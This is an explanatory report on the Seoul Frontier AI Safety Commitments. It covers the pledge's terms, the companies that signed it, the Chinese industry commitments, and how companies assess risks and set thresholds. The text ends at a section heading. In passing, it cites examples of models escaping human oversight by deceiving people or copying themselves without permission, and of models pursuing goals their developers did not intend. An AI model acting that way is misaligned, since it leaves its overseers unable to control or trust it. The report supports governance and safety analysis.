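# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the companies that signed them

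## What was agreed in Seoul and how the document is built

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a document explaining how it measures these risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all.

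The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the two-day summit, six months after the first in the series at Bletchley Park in England. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired a virtual session of world leaders on the first day, according to *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK Government press release that announced the pledge. The two countries' technology ministers, Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan, chaired a ministers' session on the second day. Most of the meetings took place online, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

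### A pledge without signatures

The Commitments have no legal force. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes them as "voluntary" in its opening paragraph. It refers to the companies as "the undersigned organisations", but the page has no signatures, only a list of names at the top, so a signatory is a company on the UK government's list. The UK Government (2024) files the text under "Guidance" on its website, although it contains companies' promises about their own conduct. The page's change record shows one revision, on 7 February 2025, which added names.

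The pledge has no regulator, complaints procedure or end date, and it sets no penalty for companies that break it. Other voluntary texts of the period went a little further on these points. The companies that made promises at the White House in 2023 intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the G7 governments undertook to develop monitoring tools for their code of conduct. MLex (2025) reported that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting tool for the G7 code on the day the UK extended the Seoul list.

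The remaining check is that outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it published and did. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the Commitments in the UK Government's release partly because he expected them to help the public judge individual companies. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that regulatory measures would have to accompany the pledge. Computer Weekly asked the UK technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department answered that the agreements spoke for themselves (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

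### The parts of the text

The document is about two printed pages long. It has a list of companies, a preamble, three outcomes with eight numbered commitments under them, and a closing paragraph of definitions, in that order.

The preamble contains the duty that is easiest to check. Signatories undertake to show how they have kept the Commitments by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. That meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anyone who reads only Commitments I to VIII will miss this duty and its deadline. The four late signatories joined on Friday 7 February, and the UK Government's record of changes shows no new deadline for them, so read literally, the Commitments gave them three days to publish a framework.

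A revision clause follows, under which companies may change their approaches if they publish the change and their reasons. The preamble then ends with a list of eight "current best practices", which signatories also commit to implement:

- red-teaming of frontier models by staff and by outsiders, which means attacking a system as an adversary would in order to find its weaknesses
- work toward sharing information
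- investment in protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from hackers and disloyal insiders
- incentives for third parties to find and report flaws
- tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- public reports on what models can do, where they fall short, and which uses suit them
- priority for research on risks to society
- development of frontier AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges

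These eight practices are separate from the eight numbered commitments. They come from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in the same order and often in the same words, but with much of the detail removed. The American version specified that companies and governments would share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The Seoul version lists only "information sharing", without specifying with whom or about what. It also omits the American call for a report on every significant new public release within scope, with contents that included safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. A company could satisfy the Seoul list by doing very little, and the American wording is a doubtful guide for signatories such as Naver or Zhipu because they never agreed to it.

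The numbered commitments are the core of the pledge.

| Outcome | Commitment | What signatories undertake to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managed risk | I | Assess the risks of their frontier models and systems across the life cycle, including before deployment |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them |
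| | III | Explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it |
| | V | Keep investing in their ability to carry out Commitments I to IV |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Adhere to Commitments I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources |
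| 3. Transparency | VII | Tell the public how they are implementing Commitments I to VI, with exceptions for safety and commercial secrets |
| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or guarding its weights against theft. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. Under Commitment IV, a company goes ahead only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold.

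The wording of the commitments affects how strictly a signatory can be judged. Each group of commitments opens with "They will", which introduces the main duties, but much of the detail is in sentences with "should". For example, risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations, and companies should explain how they chose their thresholds. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, each time softening a duty to test during training, to weigh evaluations, or to involve governments. A company has therefore plainly broken its promise if it publishes no thresholds, but if it sets them without consulting its government, it can reply that consultation was not appropriate.

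### What the terms mean

The Commitments apply only to **frontier AI**, which means general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in capability. A *model* here is the trained program, while a *system* is the product around it, with parts such as content filters and a user interface. Because the definition depends on what the most advanced models can do, a model that met it in May 2024 could fall outside it a year later even if it had not changed. No one is assigned to decide which models qualify, so a company whose best model trails the leaders can argue that the numbered commitments do not yet apply to anything it has built, although it has still promised to publish a framework.

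A **safety framework** is the public document in which a company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The closing paragraph does not define the term, but a parenthesis in Commitment VIII ties the framework to the matters in Commitments I to VI. Companies give these documents various titles, and researchers often call them frontier safety policies. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a framework that met the Seoul terms would contain the core elements of such a policy.

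A **threshold** is the level at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, counts as intolerable. Companies may define it by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a mixture of these. The only firm requirement for its form is that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed the threshold. The framework that OpenAI (2023) adopted before the summit used thresholds of this kind. A model reached the "high" level for biological and similar threats if, for example, it gave meaningfully improved help that would let someone with only basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a known threat. OpenAI scored each model before and after mitigations, and could not release a model that still scored "high" afterwards.

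The Commitments do not define **severe risk**. The closest thing to an official explanation is a statement that ministers issued the following day, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers gave two examples, a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Neither example covers cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tracked in their frameworks. The examples do not bind the companies, and each signatory chooses which risks its framework covers.

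A **home government** is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, such as France for Mistral AI or China for Zhipu. The term appears in the passages on evaluations, setting thresholds and sharing confidential information, so the government involved differs from company to company. The UK keeps the list of signatories but has no special role with companies based elsewhere.

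### Where the wording came from

When the UK Government announced the pledge, it named the American voluntary commitments, the agreements at Bletchley and the G7's Hiroshima code as forerunners. The American text came first, in July 2023. Seven companies made those commitments, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and all seven were among the original Seoul signatories. The Seoul document took its list of best practices from the American text, which had no thresholds and no promise to stop.

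The Hiroshima code followed in October 2023, with eleven actions for any organisation that builds advanced AI. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the English text as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It contains an early version of a prohibition, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. This is broader than anything in the Commitments, and also harder to apply, because the code gives companies no procedure for deciding in advance what "substantial" means.

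The idea of setting the limit in advance came from the companies and from the British government. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions at each level. If the company's models advanced faster than its precautions, the policy implicitly required a pause in training more powerful ones. Anthropic credited the research group ARC Evals, now called METR, with the approach that inspired the policy.

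Five weeks later the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which listed the same idea first among nine processes and called it "responsible capability scaling". The seven practices under that heading closely resemble the later Seoul text. Companies would assess risks before developing or deploying a model, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to mitigations at each threshold and then reassess the remaining risk. They would also prepare to pause if the mitigations were not ready, share details with governments, and hold named people accountable. Officials presented all of this as a set of options and stressed that it was not policy. On 27 October six companies published their safety policies at the government's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

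In Seoul, companies did not take on several measures recommended in the 2023 paper. The paper advised them to inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold and again before deployment, whereas the Commitments contain a general duty to share information with trusted actors. The paper also recommended outside verification that a company was following its policy. Under the Commitments, companies instead explain what role, if any, outsiders have. The paper proposed thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, while the Commitments have a single sentence on whether a breach can be assessed. The Commitments are firmer in one respect, because Commitment IV contains an outright promise where the paper discussed preparing to pause.

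The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement issued at the Bletchley summit on 2 November, records that governments and ten industry participants recognised the importance of working together to test new models before and after release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute to carry out this testing. According to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly, three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the institute pre-release access by late April 2024. Governments were therefore seeking more voluntary commitments at Seoul while companies were still behind on their earlier ones.

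Two more companies published frameworks before the Seoul summit. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, with four levels of risk in each of four areas. It barred the company from deploying models that scored above "medium" after mitigations and from further developing those that scored above "high". Google DeepMind released its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and tests meant to give warning before a model reached them. The company aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, when the Seoul deadline also fell.

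According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, these three documents inspired the frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised. The pledge therefore required the least of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had already published such documents. The other thirteen signatories had not.

### Other texts from the same two days

Three other documents from the summit have similar names, and people often confuse them with the Commitments.

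Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, with an annex on cooperation between publicly backed AI safety institutes. The Declaration mentions the Commitments once, in a sentence about the particular responsibility of organisations that develop frontier AI. It "notes" them, which in diplomatic language is weaker than "welcome", the word the same leaders used for their own annex. Neither China nor any company is a party to the Declaration, though the Chinese company Zhipu agreed to the Commitments on 21 May.

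Ministers from 27 countries and the representative of the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May. Of the three documents, it is the easiest to confuse with the company pledge because both concern thresholds. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan said that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. The Commitments do not oblige a company to adopt a threshold that governments propose, although Commitment II calls for thresholds that align with relevant international agreements to which the company's home government is a party. China took part in the discussions in person but did not sign this statement either.

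The Seoul AI Business Pledge is also a voluntary promise by companies, but it covers a much wider range of subjects than the Commitments. Fourteen firms announced it on 22 May at the Global AI Forum, a side event of the summit, as The Korea Times reported in *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), companies promise internal risk management, work on watermarking, help for start-ups, training for workers, and services for vulnerable groups. They recognise the Commitments but leave out their central terms, the thresholds and the promise to halt.

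Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made both pledges over the two days. Six joined only the Business Pledge: Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom. Cisco joined it in August 2024. The Commitments do not require any of these seven to produce a safety framework. Amazon, Meta, xAI and five others agreed only to the Commitments. In 2024, seventeen developers in China agreed to a separate set of "AI Safety Commitments", which did not make them signatories of the Seoul Commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* describes the Chinese text as similar in aim, with promises to define "safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout development and deployment.

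## Who signed, and who did not

Twenty companies have agreed to the Commitments. Eleven have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada and France. None has its headquarters in Britain, although the UK government helped to organise the pledge and keeps the list. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the list published by the UK and South Korean governments includes only its American parent, Google, so the signatory's home government is that of the United States.

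| Signatory | Headquarters | Home government | Type of business | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Seattle | United States | Online retail and cloud computing | 21 May 2024 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | United States | AI developer (Claude) | 21 May 2024 |
| Cohere | Toronto | Canada | AI developer selling to businesses | 21 May 2024 |
| Google | Mountain View, California | United States | Search, advertising and cloud computing; AI developer (Gemini) | 21 May 2024 |
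| G42 | Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | AI and cloud computing group | 21 May 2024 |
| IBM | Armonk, New York | United States | Business software and computing services | 21 May 2024 |
| Inflection AI | Palo Alto, California | United States | AI developer (the Pi chatbot) | 21 May 2024 |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | United States | Social networks; AI developer (Llama) | 21 May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | United States | Software and cloud computing | 21 May 2024 |
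| Mistral AI | Paris | France | AI developer | 21 May 2024 |
| Naver | Seongnam | South Korea | Search engine and online services | 21 May 2024 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | United States | AI developer (ChatGPT) | 21 May 2024 |
| Samsung Electronics | Suwon | South Korea | Phones, appliances and memory chips | 21 May 2024 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | State research institute (Falcon) | 21 May 2024 |
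| xAI | Palo Alto, California | United States | AI developer (Grok) | 21 May 2024 |
| Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai | Beijing | China | AI developer (GLM) | 21 May 2024 |
| 01.AI | Beijing | China | AI developer | 7 February 2025 |
| Magic | San Francisco | United States | AI developer focused on writing code | 7 February 2025 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | China | AI developer and maker of chatbots | 7 February 2025 |
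| NVIDIA | Santa Clara, California | United States | AI chips | 7 February 2025 |

Press reports are not always reliable on where these companies belong. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, for example, put Cohere among the European signatories.

The UK Government press release quoted a representative or adviser of thirteen of the first sixteen signatories, all except Mistral, Naver and Samsung. The other four companies joined with less publicity. MLex (2025) found their names in an update to the UK's document, and the British technology ministry did not respond to its requests for comment.

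### The Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies

Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has released language models under the name GLM since March 2021. In January 2025 it ranked third in market share among Chinese companies that sell language models to businesses, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

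MiniMax builds models that handle several kinds of media, as well as chatbots that play characters. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a Taiwanese investor and former executive at Google and Microsoft.

Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have not agreed to the Commitments. Both have backed Zhipu and MiniMax, according to MLex, but a pledge by a company they invest in does not cover their own models.

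Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and trains language models with a strong emphasis on Korean. Samsung Electronics is mainly a manufacturer and has been interested in AI largely for features in its phones and appliances. Its published safety framework is for AI that runs on devices, as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* points out.

The two Emirati signatories are close to their government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Microsoft, another signatory, announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 a month before the Seoul summit. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's research council and makes the Falcon models. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said in the UK Government release that the institute was committed to making its language models open source.

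Commitment II treats home governments as "trusted actors" who can advise a company on its thresholds. The Technology Innovation Institute's home government is also its owner, so that government's advice would be a much weaker check than the outside advice a company such as Anthropic would receive.

### Which signatories built frontier models

The British government described the first sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", but most of them were not building models that could "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Neither the British nor the South Korean government published which companies met that test, so sorting the signatories by it is a matter of judgement.

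OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly met the commitments' definition of frontier AI in May 2024. Meta, Mistral and xAI were close, and whether they met it depends on how strictly one reads "match". Inflection had been a contender, but Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute were further behind. Singer called Zhipu a "frontier AI company", although its models also trailed the American leaders.

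Amazon and Microsoft are harder to classify. Their own models were weaker than the best, but both sold access to models from the leading developers. The Commitments cover systems as well as models, so a product that Microsoft builds around an OpenAI model can count as frontier AI even though Microsoft did not train the model.

None of the four companies that joined in February 2025 clearly qualified at that point. NVIDIA was important for its chips. Magic was trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by automating research and programming, and had no widely used model. MiniMax and 01.AI had capable models, but neither company was leading the field even within China.

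A company below the frontier has no current model to assess under Commitment I or hold back under Commitment IV. It still owes a safety framework, but the framework can be conditional. The company can say how it will notice that it is approaching the frontier and what it will do then. METR has drafted an example of such a document for "pre-frontier" AI.

Zhipu's case shows how much can depend on the definition. In June 2026 the company, by then called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. How close it came to the most advanced models varied by test. GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a test of rewriting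 software in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai could therefore argue that GLM-5.2 fell outside the Commitments, even though it was far more capable than any model that existed when the company joined. GLM-5.2 still posed risks, even though rivals had better models. In CAISI's tests, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. Although Z.ai was behind the leaders, it delayed releasing the weights of the next version because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article.

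Conversely, if a signatory such as Naver or 01.AI released a model that matched the leading ones, the definition would make all eight numbered commitments apply to it immediately, without a new signature.

### Changes since February 2025

An archived copy from June 2026 of the list of signatories kept by the UK and Republic of Korea governments shows no additions or withdrawals after 7 February 2025. The Commitments contain no procedure for a company to leave or for removing one that fails to comply. A company's presence on the list is therefore evidence that it once agreed to the Commitments, but poor evidence of what it does now.

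Some signatories have changed their name or owner since signing. Zhipu became Z.ai and listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so. CAISI put its value at $7 billion when it listed and $65 billion by mid-July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The Commitments do not specify what happens to a signatory's promises when it has a new owner, and neither government has published guidance on this.

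Several signatories have also made newer pledges, which are separate documents and did not add anyone to the Seoul list:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, reported.
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.
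- Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft are among the companies behind the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted them after a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported in December 2026.

All of these companies were already on the Seoul list. The newer pledges did little to bring in developers that had stayed outside it.

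### The developers missing from the list

The most important companies that have not agreed to the Commitments are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Moonshot AI. Singer says organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and cautions that their absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest.

In January 2025, ten days before more companies signed, Singer gave examples of Chinese models at or near the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models that competed with OpenAI's o1, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests. Tencent's Hunyuan was arguably the best open-weight model in the world. None of these developers joined in February. Two less prominent Chinese companies did, which raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

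The absence has become more important over time. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases. In July 2026 Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open model by parameter count, according to IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*.

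Governments can examine such a model without a promise from its developer, because the weights are public. American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 that same month on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Governments can learn from such tests what a released model can do, but the tests cannot replace a developer's promise to hold a dangerous model back, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

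Outside China the gaps are smaller. South Korea's LG AI Research and SK Telecom, for example, joined only the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

### The Chinese industry commitments

Most of the Chinese developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments have endorsed different ones. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based social enterprise, seventeen companies endorsed the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry.

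AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has an English translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) that lists the seventeen signatories by their legal names. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The others are Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI and the security company 360. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul commitments, while Moonshot is on neither list.

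Parts of the six Chinese commitments are very close to the Seoul text. Both include red-teaming, publishing what models can and cannot do, and using AI to help with the world's problems. Singer concluded from the shared language that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described the two as closely mirroring each other. That description is fair for testing and transparency, but it leaves out the central part of the Seoul pledge.

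| | Seoul Commitments | Chinese commitments of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models generally, with extra attention to large ones |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model reaches the limit | An explicit process, up to not developing or deploying the model | Nothing specific |
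| Main public document | Safety framework, due by February 2025 | None required, but companies disclose their safety measures |
| Open-source releases | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Training and user data | Not mentioned | Checks for tampering, encryption and access controls |

Unlike a Seoul threshold, a Chinese "baseline" does not mark the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. The Chinese phrase is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", which could include a company's commercial needs as well as the public's safety. Companies do not have to publish the baselines, explain how they chose them or check whether a model has crossed one.

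The Chinese commitments have no equivalent to the promise to halt in Commitment IV of the Seoul text. The Chinese companies agreed to test models before releasing or updating them, but the text does not connect the results to a decision about release. A company that tested a model, found a severe risk it could not reduce and released the model anyway would break Commitment IV, but would not clearly break any sentence of the Chinese text. The domestic commitments therefore do not substitute for what Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in Seoul.

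Singer suggests an economic reason for the omission. China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and after the harsh regulation of technology companies during the pandemic, strict red lines could have looked like another crackdown. This is plausible, but Singer cites no account from the people who drafted the text.

The Chinese text is broader in other ways. It applies to companies whose models are well behind the leaders, so a signatory cannot claim exemption by arguing that its models are not frontier AI. It also covers open-source releases, which are central to the business of companies such as DeepSeek.

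CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which data they used for evaluations. The Seoul pledge gives no organisation the job of following up. CAICT pointed the signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references, according to Concordia AI. CAICT and the alliance later launched a website summarising 43 common practices, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found them generic and of little help in judging individual companies.

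### The July 2025 update

CAICT and several partners released a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with the official English title *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. The first five commitments are essentially unchanged. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, published the full text in Chinese and English.

The sixth now includes assessing how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk situations. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the updated text does not define the risks. The 2024 version also called on companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The update dropped that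 passage, which was the closest the earlier text came to addressing the danger of a model escaping human control.

A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing good practice in risk assessment. The update still uses baselines instead of the Seoul text's thresholds and still contains no promise to halt.

It is unclear exactly which companies signed the new version, because the published text does not list them. Concordia AI reported that the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined the original seventeen, which would make twenty-two. But AI Frontiers listed DeepSeek, which had signed the 2024 version, as absent from the second round.

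The alliance has since led a further pledge on the safety of AI agents, which thirteen companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had signed neither text, and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent to the Seoul thresholds. Their framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain. Zhang and colleagues explain that crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The laboratory offered the framework as a model for other developers, but neither version of the Chinese industry commitments requires companies to adopt it.

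## Assessing risks, setting thresholds and planning mitigations

Commitments I, II, III and V cover the technical work behind a safety framework. A company that skips this work cannot carry out Commitment IV either, because it cannot know when to stop.

Companies have interpreted these duties very differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve signatories as of December 2025 and quotes them at length. Several companies have since changed theirs. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), for example, introduced a new version in April.

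### Assessing the risks (Commitment I)

Under Commitment I, a company must assess a model before deploying it. Assessment before and during training is required only "as appropriate", so the company decides whether to do it. Skipping these earlier assessments can matter because a capable model poses risks before its release. Thieves could steal its weights, and staff may already be using it.

The text does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether the duty covers use inside the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly covers internal use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model its staff use could pose much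 greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, either by automating AI research or by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by the time the analysis is published.

A framework that fulfils Commitment I should specify when tests take place. Naver aims to evaluate its systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, according to extracts quoted by METR. Microsoft runs its first tests during the main stage of training, after that stage and before deployment, then repeats them at least every six months. However, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

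Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes something close to an assessment before training. For each frontier model, Meta writes down what abilities it expects the model to have, how much computing power the model will need and how it plans to release it. Meta then looks for similar models, its own or other companies', and uses them to anticipate risks and track the new model's progress.

Companies behind the frontier have simpler ways to assess risk. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below it. Magic, a coding start-up, committed to adding a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. Both companies assume that benchmark scores track danger, and G42 also relies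 on others having tested the comparison model well.

Even a careful test can miss abilities that a determined user would find. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, for example by giving it tools, improving the instructions or training it further so that it stops refusing. Meta typically tests a version of its model without safety mitigations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a minimum estimate of what people might get a model to do. Readers of a company's results should check which version it tested and how thorough the elicitation was.

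Under Commitment I, companies should also consider the setting in which people will use a model and how well the existing safeguards work. Meta distinguishes five settings, from internal use to open release of the weights, and plans its tests accordingly. Google DeepMind considers its own release less likely to add much risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. The Commitments do not forbid this reasoning, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

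The duty to consider outside evaluations, including those by home governments, is weak, and OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions, outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic must see almost everything in the report and publish their comments. They review the company's account of its evidence, but the rule does not require them to test the model themselves.

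### What Commitment II requires of a threshold

Because Commitment II includes the words "unless adequately mitigated", a company can still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. News that a model has "reached" a threshold is therefore not evidence that the company broke its promise. The company must also monitor how close a model is to a threshold. Five further demands use the weaker "should".

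**Outside input.** Under the commitments, companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Meta holds workshops to identify possible catastrophes, with outside experts where relevant, and says some risks will necessarily require work with government officials. OpenAI says it uses feedback where appropriate from groups including academics, industry bodies, the US government and the European Commission. These statements do not show what advice the companies received or whether they followed it. A named adviser and a change that resulted from the advice would be better evidence.

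The requirement that thresholds align with international agreements gives companies little guidance so far. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but they do not specify how much help from an AI model is too much. The shared thresholds that ministers in Seoul agreed to develop would give companies a more precise standard.

In practice, domestic and European law has had more influence. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The newer framework defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. These figures match California's, although California also counts serious injuries. The European code requires companies to set measurable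 risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

A company should explain how it chose its thresholds. Google DeepMind derives its critical levels from the main ways in which a model could cause severe harm. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, then works out the scenarios that could lead to them and the abilities each scenario would require. These explanations usefully describe a method, but they do not show why either company considers one level of harm tolerable and a slightly higher one intolerable.

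Companies should describe specific situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Meta's first framework, as quoted by METR, gave the good example of a model that could break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. OpenAI gives examples beside each level in three of its four risk categories. It has no such levels for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, because it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before release.

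The commitments do not specify who should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can check would technically satisfy them. How much an outsider can check depends largely on the kind of threshold.

### The kinds of threshold

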